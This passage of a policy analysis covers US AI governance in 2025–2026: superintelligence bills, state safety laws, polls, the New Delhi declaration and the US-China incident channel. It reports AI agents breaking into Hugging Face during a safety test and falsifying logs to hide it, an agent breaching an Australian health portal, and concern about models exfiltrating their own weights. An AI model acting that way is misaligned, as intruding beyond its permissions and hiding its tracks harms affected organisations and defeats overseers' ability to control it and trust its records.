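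The bill is more precise about superintelligence, which it defines as AI that can work independently for long periods toward broad goals, match or exceed people at most mental tasks, and potentially change itself in ways that could escape human control. The Energy Department would assess whether AI could reach this level or "pose existential threats to humanity", and would give Congress options for preventing or managing it, including nationalization, a more drastic step than any in Biden's order.

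Hawley and Blumenthal therefore took the most serious warnings as seriously as the signers of the appeals did, but they treated a danger to humanity as a reason for an American law. Their bill's stated purpose is to help Congress "safeguard American citizens", and it mentions other countries' governments only as possible adversaries. Hawley's office titled its press release *Hawley, Blumenthal Introduce Bipartisan AI Evaluation Legislation to Put Americans First* (2025).

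Republican Senator Jim Banks of Indiana raised the same danger within the race framing. In *AI Next Steps Letter* (Banks, 2026), he wrote to Kratsios, Lutnick and three other senior officials on 14 May. He praised the administration, then said there were "unresolved questions" about whether people could keep powerful AI under control, especially as companies pursued superintelligence. He asked whether companies should have to report a model that tries to copy its own weights out of their systems, and what the government would do if a company refused to share information voluntarily.

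Banks also wanted the United States to be the first country with AI that outperforms humans at AI research. Such a system could improve itself rapidly, which is one of the main ways people fear losing control of AI. He recognized that the country had a "dual mandate" to win the race and manage the risks, but he did not explain what it should do if it built such a system before anyone knew how to control it. His letter is still good evidence that a senator could believe in the race with China and also worry about losing control of American AI.

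### The appeals reach a bill

In March 2026, supporters of the U.S. Senate's *Artificial Intelligence Data Center Moratorium Act* (2026) quoted the superintelligence statement, in which Hinton, Bengio and others called for a ban on superintelligence. The quotation appears in the bill's summary, *Artificial Intelligence Data Center Moratorium Act Section by Section* (2026), which also quotes the 2023 pause letter.

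Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar went further in September with the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, which would permanently prohibit superintelligence and pause the development of advanced AI until a new federal department wrote safety rules. Companies that broke the law could face what Sanders's office called the "corporate death penalty", and individuals up to 20 years in prison. In the House version, the pause would cover systems trained with at least 10^25 calculations, a tenth of the threshold in Hawley's bill, according to The Standard's *Democrat calls for AI development pause and superintelligence ban*.

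Of these bills, Sanders and Casar's came closest to the humanity-wide appeals, because they wanted the ban to apply everywhere. It would make it American policy to seek international agreements that stop anyone from building superintelligence, and to use export controls as well. In the Office of Sen. Bernie Sanders' *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence*, Sanders said that the American people "and people throughout the world" must determine humanity's future. In the same release, Casar warned of the risk to the "security, freedom, and lives of Americans".

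Several employees of leading AI companies supported the bill, including Swante Scholz, a software engineer at Google DeepMind, who said in a personal capacity that the most likely outcome of the current path was "an existential catastrophe for humanity". But Cappelletti (2026) pointed out in *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* that the bill had little chance in a Republican Congress that had struggled to agree on much milder rules. Even its supporters might question its definition of superintelligence, which covers any AI that surpasses humans and any system able to destroy or disempower humanity. A regulator would have to establish that ability without seeing it used.

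Most of the other proposals that were waiting for the new Congress in late 2026 concerned domestic safety. Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026), a law firm's survey, describes these among others:

| Proposal | Sponsor | What it would do |
|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act | Jay Obernolte, Republican | Require incident reports and independent audits; let the Commerce Secretary suspend a model that "presents an imminent catastrophic risk" |
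| AI Kill Switch Act | Ted Lieu, Democrat | Require the technical ability to shut AI systems down; let the Homeland Security Secretary order a shutdown after certain catastrophes |
| Human Control Over AI Act (planned) | Ro Khanna, Democrat | Bar models that can improve themselves until safeguards exist; punish "crimes against humanity" committed by deploying AI |
| Policy framework | Maria Cantwell, Democrat | Require prompt reports of serious incidents, including loss of control over AI agents |

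Khanna's phrase comes from international criminal law, but he would punish the crime under an American statute. The others are mostly about companies' obligations to the American government.

Democrats won majorities in both houses of Congress in November 2026, which made some of these ideas more likely to get a vote. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame et al., 2026) reports that a new House caucus on AI safety has chairs from both parties and wants to curb AI's dangers without giving up American leadership. Wiener, the California state senator who signed the Red Lines call, won a House seat.

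The new majority may still pass very little. Trump can veto bills, and agreement between the parties is fragile. Representative Lori Trahan, a Democrat who wrote the FRONTIER Act with Obernolte, was considering advancing a stricter version without him. Incoming committee leaders were also lobbying against a special panel on AI to protect their own jurisdiction.

### The states

States acted on AI after the Senate voted 99 to 1 on 1 July 2025 to remove a provision from Trump's budget bill that would have discouraged them from regulating it for years. Three weeks later, the White House published an AI Action Plan that criticized burdensome state rules.

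The vote was a large defeat for the administration's approach to regulation, but it was not about human extinction, and many senators who voted to protect state AI laws had probably never worried about superintelligence. Marsha Blackburn, the Tennessee Republican who led the effort, said the provision could let technology companies exploit children, creators and conservatives. Others defended the right of states to make their own laws.

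California then passed a law, written by Wiener, that did address extreme risks. Governor Gavin Newsom signed it on 29 September 2025, the same day that Hawley and Blumenthal introduced their bill. It requires large developers of frontier models to publish how they manage catastrophic risks and to report serious safety incidents to the state. A risk is catastrophic under the law if a single incident could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause over $1 billion in damage, and the law lists a model evading its developer's control as one possible cause. New York's governor signed a similar law, the RAISE Act, in December.

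California's lawmakers included loss of control in ordinary public safety law, with a threshold that a court could apply. In the Red Lines call, Wiener had asked all governments to act on behalf of humanity, but he wrote the state law to protect the public from identifiable incidents. A state cannot negotiate a treaty, so he legislated on the part of the problem that he could.

Trump tried again in December 2025, signing an order that told federal agencies to sue states whose AI laws were "onerous" and to limit those states' access to some federal money, including broadband funds. ArcaMax reported that the order followed failed attempts in Congress to override state laws, and that members of both parties had opposed those attempts. The order also told Kratsios and Sacks to recommend a national standard to replace the state laws. When Kratsios next appeared on Capitol Hill, he avoided giving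 details.

The administration renewed its request in a National AI Policy Framework. A week later, Senator Brian Schatz of Hawaii and five colleagues introduced a bill to repeal the December order, according to Maui Now's *Schatz, colleagues introduce legislation to repeal Trump’s AI Moratorium*. The bill's title refers to "Americans' Right to Decide" on AI laws. Kratsios had made much the same argument against the UN, that AI governance must be local, and he now had to explain why it did not apply to California.

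### What Americans told pollsters

The organizers of the superintelligence statement released a poll with it in October 2025. According to Futurism's *Steves Unite*, more than 73% of Americans surveyed supported "robust" regulation of advanced AI, and about 64% thought nobody should build superintelligence until someone could prove it safe or controllable. The organizers had an interest in the result, and most respondents had probably thought little about superintelligence before the interviewer described it. The poll is better evidence that the demand did not put people off than that two thirds of Americans had formed a firm view.

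Independent polls a year later had similar results. In *Will AI harm humans?*, a survey published on 18 September 2026, CBS News found that most Americans worried AI models would act on their own to harm people. They were optimistic about AI's scientific benefits and wanted to slow its development but not stop it. Sanders went further and wanted a pause.

The Associated Press and NORC, a research center at the University of Chicago, polled American adults about the pace of AI from 24 to 28 September 2026. *Most Americans say AI is developing too fast, poll finds* (2026), an AP story in the Los Angeles Times, reports that 64% thought the pace of AI development was "too fast", 27% "about right" and 8% "too slow". *Poll Finds 64 Percent Of Americans Say AI Is Developing Too Fast* (Pointer, 2026) reports that Democrats were more worried than Republicans, by 76% to 54%. People under 30 were more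 worried than people over 60.

The pollsters also asked how important several aims should be for the US government. These are the shares who called each one "extremely" or "very" important:

| Aim for the US government | Share who called it highly important |
|---|---|
| Keeping AI under human control | About 8 in 10 |
| Protecting workers | About 8 in 10 |
| Promoting technological innovation | About half |
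| Competing with China | Slightly under half |

Most Republicans and most Democrats agreed on the first two aims. Republicans were more likely than Democrats to want to compete with countries like China, the aim at the center of the AI Action Plan, but human control was far more popular overall. Two thirds of adults disapproved of how Trump was handling AI. On AI, 23% preferred the Democrats, 21% preferred the Republicans, and 39% trusted neither party.

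People can call both human control and competition highly important, so these answers do not show which they would choose if the two conflicted. A pollster could test the administration's argument about China by asking whether people would accept a slower American industry if China did not slow down. The questions about pace and priorities also do not show whether people want a treaty, an American regulator or simply more careful companies.

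"Too fast" can also mean many things. Ron Theusch, a 58-year-old truck driver in Minnesota, told AP that his greatest fear was losing his job to self-driving trucks, though he also brought up the film *The Terminator*. Others worried about children or losing personal connections. In an exit poll from the November elections, 56% of voters called AI and data centers a "crucial or major factor" in their vote for Congress, according to Crowell & Moring. The pollsters combined the two subjects, so that figure includes people angry about a data center's electricity use. Voters passed more than 40 local measures to restrict data centers the same day.

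### Did the government's position change opinion?

None of these polls can show whether the administration's rejection of the global AI safety framing made Americans more or less worried, because the pollsters measured opinion without varying what people had heard about the government's position. The 64% who opposed building unproven superintelligence in 2025 and the 64% who thought AI was developing too fast in 2026 answered different questions, so the matching figures do not mean that opinion stayed the same.

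The party gap is consistent with the administration's message having influenced Republicans, who listen more to Trump and were less worried than Democrats about the speed of AI. But Republicans also tend to be warier of regulating business, so they might have given the same answers if Vance and Kratsios had never spoken. Even after twenty months of hearing that American AI had to win, more than half of Republicans thought AI was moving too fast.

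Other events could easily have worried people without the government first admitting the danger. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents escaped a testing environment and broke into Hugging Face's systems. By September, the heads of leading AI companies were asking for a slower pace, and the CBS and AP polls followed within weeks.

An experiment could separate these causes better than a poll. Researchers would randomly assign people to read a statement by an American official dismissing existential risk, a statement by an official accepting it as a danger shared by all countries, or an unrelated text, then ask all three groups the same questions about regulation, China and international agreements. Any sizeable difference between the groups would come from the official's position, because the assignment is random.

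A test that only compared a message about humanity with one about beating China could help campaigners choose the more effective wording, but it would not measure what happens when a government rejects the warning. Even an experiment that did measure this would cover only a few minutes of reading, while Americans heard the administration's position for almost two years, alongside everything else they heard about AI.

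## Did the position leave room for agreements on AI danger?

The rejection of global governance left room for non-binding agreements. In February 2026 the United States signed a declaration on AI with more than 80 other countries, a day after Kratsios told their delegates that the United States "totally" rejected global governance. In September Trump and Xi Jinping agreed to set up a channel through which their governments could warn each other about AI incidents. But Trump has accepted no international limit on what American companies may build, and his officials have given the UN no part in the talks with China.

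### The New Delhi declaration

India hosted the fourth summit in the series that began at Bletchley Park. Kratsios, who led the American delegation, welcomed the change in the summits' titles from AI safety to AI action to AI impact, but doubted that it was "much more than cosmetic". He complained that too many international forums, including the UN's Global Dialogue, maintained "a general atmosphere of fear". The Dialogue had not yet held its first full meeting, so he can only have been judging its launch and the speeches around it.

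He was slightly milder about risk than at the Security Council five months earlier, when he listed existential risk among "ideological fixations". In New Delhi his examples of "risk-focused obsessions" were climate and equity, and he warned separately against building policy on "safety and speculative risks". He said this focus would protect incumbents and shut developing countries out of the AI economy.

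Kratsios's "speculative" objection is better than the "ideological" one because it is about evidence, so opponents can answer it by showing that a risk has materialized. In the same speech, he presented AI agents as a promising product and announced a program in which industry would write standards for them so that the public could trust them. Five months later, a large group of agents broke into another company's systems.

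Leaders' representatives finished the summit's declaration late on Saturday 21 February, a day later than expected. Fortune (2026) reported that 88 countries and international organizations endorsed it, including the United States and China, while Brookings counted 91 besides the United States. Russia and Iran also signed, according to the government technology website MeriTalk. The signatories called "secure, trustworthy and robust AI" the foundation of public trust but made no concrete commitments and listed only voluntary initiatives, according to Daily Sabah's *Global summit urges ‘secure, trustworthy’ AI but offers no binding steps* (2026).

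They also promised international cooperation "respecting national sovereignty", a phrase that could have come from Kratsios's speech (The National, 2026). The Indian government said the declaration was meant to stress that all of humanity should share AI's benefits equitably. Participants in New Delhi talked about spreading prosperity to everyone rather than about a catastrophe that could affect everyone, as participants at Bletchley had.

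Kratsios had warned countries against joining "purely symbolic" international efforts, yet the United States signed a declaration that seems purely symbolic, since it contained no commitments. The most likely explanation is that the administration cared about the wording. In Paris, the Americans had reportedly disliked the passages on inclusive and sustainable AI and on international frameworks, and they had less to object to in a text about growth and sovereignty. In practice, "we totally reject global governance" did not prevent the United States from signing a statement with most of the world's large powers, as long as the statement contained no commitments.

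### Agents, a letter and two chief executives

In July, nearly 700 AI agents built with OpenAI models broke into Hugging Face during a safety test and falsified logs to try to hide it. Australia later said that an OpenAI agent had breached a government health data portal. *US, China plan AI incident channel*, an article from the US government's international broadcaster, VOA, reports both incidents and cites Reuters for the first.

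In both incidents, agents entered systems they had no permission to enter, and in the Hugging Face case they also covered their tracks. Neither incident came close to the irreversible loss of control that Bengio had described to the Security Council. Someone who had called such behavior speculative in February could no longer do so in August, though they could still call human extinction speculative.

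Political pressure grew with the incidents. In July, a letter titled "Pacing the Frontier" asked the US government to back an international effort. On 23 September, Sam Altman of OpenAI and Dario Amodei of Anthropic told the Security Council that AI could be a risk to everyone, AP reported. A scientist with no commercial stake in AI had given the same warning a year earlier, but Altman's and Amodei's companies were building the most advanced models.

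Vance's question about incumbents applies to both men, because slowing AI development would help the companies that already lead. But OpenAI's agents had caused the Hugging Face break-in, and a chief executive who wanted only to protect his market would probably not publicize his product's failures.

The pressure continued after the government had responded. On 22 November Alexandr Wang, Meta's chief AI officer, published an essay in which he found it "hard to imagine" humanity keeping control of a superintelligence a thousand times smarter than people. Meta's leaders had been notably absent from the 2023 extinction statement. Representative Yassamin Ansari, a Democrat, shared the essay and called for Congress to ban superintelligence, according to VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*. ("SI" is the administration's abbreviation for "super intelligence".)

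### The talks with China

Trump and Xi agreed during Trump's visit to Beijing in May 2026 that their governments would hold a dialogue on AI, according to *China, U.S. agree on intergovernmental dialogue on AI* (2026), a report by China's state news agency, Xinhua. The Hugging Face incident happened two months later, so it cannot explain why the two governments decided to talk, though it may have affected what they talked about.

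Officials held the first session in September during a round of trade negotiations, according to China's Commerce Ministry in Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026). This setting suggests that Washington saw AI safety partly as a trade issue. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent became the main American spokesman on the subject, and AI safety shared the agenda with tariffs and investment.

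On 25 September, at the end of Xi's state visit to Washington, the White House announced a "U.S.-China Super Intelligence Dialogue" on risks and benefits, and a channel through which the two governments would report incidents to each other. The next exchange was due by November. The Chinese government made the same announcement but called the talks the "China-U.S. AI Dialogue". *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both texts. According to Mint's *US-China AI hotline*, Trump wrote that Xi had seemed to like the new term, and Beijing replied that it "respects the US side's wording".

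The announcement did not define an incident or name a danger. Bessent said the two sides might discuss risks such as autonomous agents that nobody can control and the spread of cyber and biological weapons to non-state groups, according to the Turkish newspaper Yeni Şafak's report *China calls US AI dialogue 'important pathway' for global governance*. A member of Trump's cabinet was now naming loss of control, which the AI Action Plan had left out, as a possible subject for talks with China.

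Trump himself did not go nearly as far. *China, US to open AI ‘comm channel’* (2026), a report on the summit, notes that he had repeatedly dismissed fears that AI could threaten humanity, while Xi said the technology must develop under human control. In September, Trump was reluctant to add new guardrails because he wanted to preserve America's lead.

### What a warning channel would need

Nuclear powers have used direct lines for decades to avoid mistaking an accident for an attack. The same reasoning applies to AI agents. If an American company's agent broke into a Chinese power grid, Beijing would have to decide quickly whether the American government had sent it, and a prompt message from Washington might prevent retaliation. This would be useful even if the two governments distrusted each other's intentions, as long as both preferred not to fight over a mistake.

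The experts VOA interviewed disagreed somewhat about what should trigger a message through the channel. Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy, suggested any case of an agent gaining unauthorized access to websites or other systems in either country. Kyle Chan of Brookings expected a higher threshold, such as an accidental cyberattack that shuts down a hospital. His colleague Melanie Sisson distinguished accidents during AI research from deliberate attacks, and thought anything affecting the control of nuclear weapons should reach both leaders quickly.

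Triolo also pointed to a harder problem. Neither government can warn the other about an incident it doesn't know about, so both would need domestic rules that require large AI companies to report serious incidents. In the United States, federal guidance of October 2026 advises developers to notify the government, but the guidance is not binding. The FRONTIER Act, which would require reports, was still waiting for the new Congress. The administration had therefore promised China a warning system that depends on a kind of regulation it had spent two years resisting, or at least on companies voluntarily reporting their own incidents.

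Each government would also have to decide how much to reveal through a channel. A useful warning about an escaped agent would include what it can do and how it got out, which is close to what an intelligence service would most like to know about a rival's models. Triolo thought that whether the channel survived would depend on how well the two sides protected such information.

Chris McGuire, a former National Security Council official now at the Council on Foreign Relations, thought the modest results of the September summit might be close to the most the two countries could agree on. China is near enough to the United States in AI to believe it can catch up, which makes both sides cautious. If he is right, the administration's dislike of global governance was only part of the obstacle, and a president who supported the UN might not have obtained much more from Xi.

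### The accord with the companies

Four days after the announcement with China, Trump signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence with the leaders of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI. The companies promised internal controls and outside auditors, but the accord is voluntary and no court can enforce it. AP described it as an agreement to "self-police". The same day, Trump vowed never to "stifle" AI.

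The accord resembles the voluntary commitments that Biden obtained from leading companies in 2023. But Biden soon added a legal duty to report, and Trump's vow made it unlikely that he would do the same. Outside auditors could still help if they had enough access and published their findings. Without a law, companies could choose friendly auditors or drop the arrangement when it became inconvenient.

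Gizmodo reported that Trump put Jay Clayton, his director of national intelligence, in charge of a new Super Intelligence Force on 4 October. The appointment reveals little about what the Force can require of anyone. An intelligence chief is a more obvious choice for dealing with spying, cyberattacks and China than for deciding whether an American model is safe to release.

### Shenzhen

On 10 November, before the next meeting between Trump and Xi, Bessent told the National Committee on US-China Relations in New York that the two countries should have no illusions about their differences on AI, according to a summary of his prepared remarks in HeadTopics' *Scott Bessent Previews US-China AI Dialogue Ahead of Shenzhen Talks* (2026). But *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026), from the Russian state news agency Sputnik, reports that he expected them to exchange best practices for testing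 advanced models before release and for keeping "human judgment firmly in command".

This was the most substantial offer in the process, since even Biden's network of safety institutes had been meant for friendly countries. It was also odd, because American officials might now discuss testing methods with Chinese officials that they had declined to show the American public.

Six days after the speech, the Commerce Department restricted remote access to certain advanced chips and servers, and China objected, according to Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026). Restricting chip access is compatible with holding safety talks, as it was under Biden, but doing both gives Chinese officials a reason to suspect that Washington uses the talks to keep its lead.

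Trump told leaders of the Asia-Pacific Economic Cooperation group in Shenzhen on 19 November that the United States would oppose "any form of globalist regulation" of AI, according to News' *US opposes ‘globalist regulation’ of AI, Trump tells APEC summit in China* (2026). He described the technology as "almost completely good" but with "some bad elements" that people had to manage very carefully. An Indian news agency's version of the speech, based on White House press pool reports and carried in Prokerala's *Trump opposes AI curbs at APEC, acknowledges risks* (2026), has "robust regulation" instead. The difference matters a little, because in that version he was rejecting strict rules of any kind, including American ones.

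Trump also spent about an hour with Xi that day. According to the Chinese government's account, Xi asked for coordination against AI's safety risks, and Trump called for cooperation on "super intelligence". The account mentions no specific safety mechanism, as EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026) points out.

Back in Washington the next day, Trump told reporters that the United States and China could work together on safeguards. He added, "Whoever wins SI wins," according to Global Times' *Trump speaks highly of China visit, signaling continued positive momentum in ties* (2026), which cites CBS News. His answer combined the race framing with an offer to cooperate on danger, and he did not explain what the two countries should do if a safeguard slowed down the country in the lead.

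Bessent then made a more definite announcement, telling CNBC that Trump and Xi had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions. This is broader than the November 2024 understanding between Biden and Xi, which covered only the use of nuclear weapons, but it is much less solid. VOA notes that neither government included it in a written statement after the talks, and according to TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*, neither has explained how it would work or be monitored.

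The word "involved" is also weak, since it covers an officer who has ten seconds to approve a target that a machine has chosen. Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council told VOA that without clear limits, commanders under wartime pressure could come to rely on the machine's recommendations. The leaders could have put something in writing, as Trump, Xi and Russian President Vladimir Putin did the same day on nuclear weapons. Their joint declaration said that a nuclear war "cannot be won and must never be fought", and promised talks on reducing nuclear risks.

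It is unclear whether the two governments held the separate session of their AI dialogue that they had promised by November. Bessent had said that the Shenzhen meeting would advance the dialogue, and Trump and Xi did discuss AI there, but the published accounts of their meeting do not describe a session of the dialogue. The two leaders were due to meet for the fourth time that year at the G20 summit in Miami in December. A few days before the summit, Elbridge Colby, the Pentagon's top policy official, said that the United States was "not pursuing the strangulation of China", according to The Korea Times' *US is not pursuing 'strangulation of China', top Pentagon official says* (2026).

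### A reversal, or the same position?

The agreements of autumn 2026 differ from the position of 2025 on some points and match it on others.

| | Position in 2025 | Talks with China, 2026 | White House accord, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Danger named | Weapons, cyberattacks and hostile governments; existential risk dismissed | Uncontrollable agents; cyber and biological weapons reaching non-state groups | Weak controls inside AI companies, by implication |
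| Parties | The United States and "like-minded" countries | The United States and China | The president and six American companies |
| Binding force | Voluntary tests at home; binding export controls sought from allies | None announced | None |
| Role of the UN | Rejected | None, though China wants a central one | None |

The first two rows support the view that the administration reversed itself. In 2025 Vance warned against working with authoritarian regimes at all, and the AI Action Plan offered cooperation only to like-minded countries. By November 2026 a cabinet member was proposing to compare testing methods with the Chinese government and worrying about agents that escape human control.

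The last two rows don't fit that view well. Trump's language in Shenzhen was at least as hostile to international rules as Kratsios's had been in New Delhi, and he used it in front of the Chinese government while negotiating with it. The United States did not rejoin the International AI Safety Report or drop its objection to the UN scientific panel.

The other reading is that the position always allowed deals between governments. Kratsios had praised cooperation among statesmen in remarks at the Security Council, and he gave this reading some support in New Delhi, where he hoped for "bilateral diplomacy". But he was talking about countries that buy American AI, and he expected the diplomacy to follow from their purchases. Trump's September 2025 offer to lead an effort against biological weapons is a better precedent because it concerned a danger that rivals share, though it involved AI as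 the remedy rather than the threat.

This second reading is right about institutions but wrong about the danger. Nothing in the 2025 texts forbade a hotline to Beijing, and talks between two governments are very different from "centralized control." But an official who believed that loss of control was an ideological fixation would have no reason to propose discussing it with China. So the administration kept its objection to international bodies and quietly weakened its dismissal of the warnings. The Hugging Face break-in is a plausible cause, although Bessent may have been less skeptical than Kratsios all along.

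China's government understands the talks differently. Its foreign ministry called them an important pathway for global governance and repeated that the UN should have the central role. Foreign Minister Wang Yi said in October that the two countries should discuss "globally applicable rules and standards", according to Xinhua's *China's top diplomat calls for China-U.S. joint efforts on AI development, governance* (2026). Beijing has an interest in presenting itself as the defender of international institutions, but it has also recognized that an agreement between the two countries would affect the rest of the world, which American officials avoid saying. Trump described the two countries as the only leading players in AI. If they agreed on how to test models before release, developers everywhere would probably have to take the agreement into account, and other governments would live under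 a standard they had no part in writing.

Those governments are not parties to the incident channel either, not even Australia, whose health portal an American company's agent had breached.
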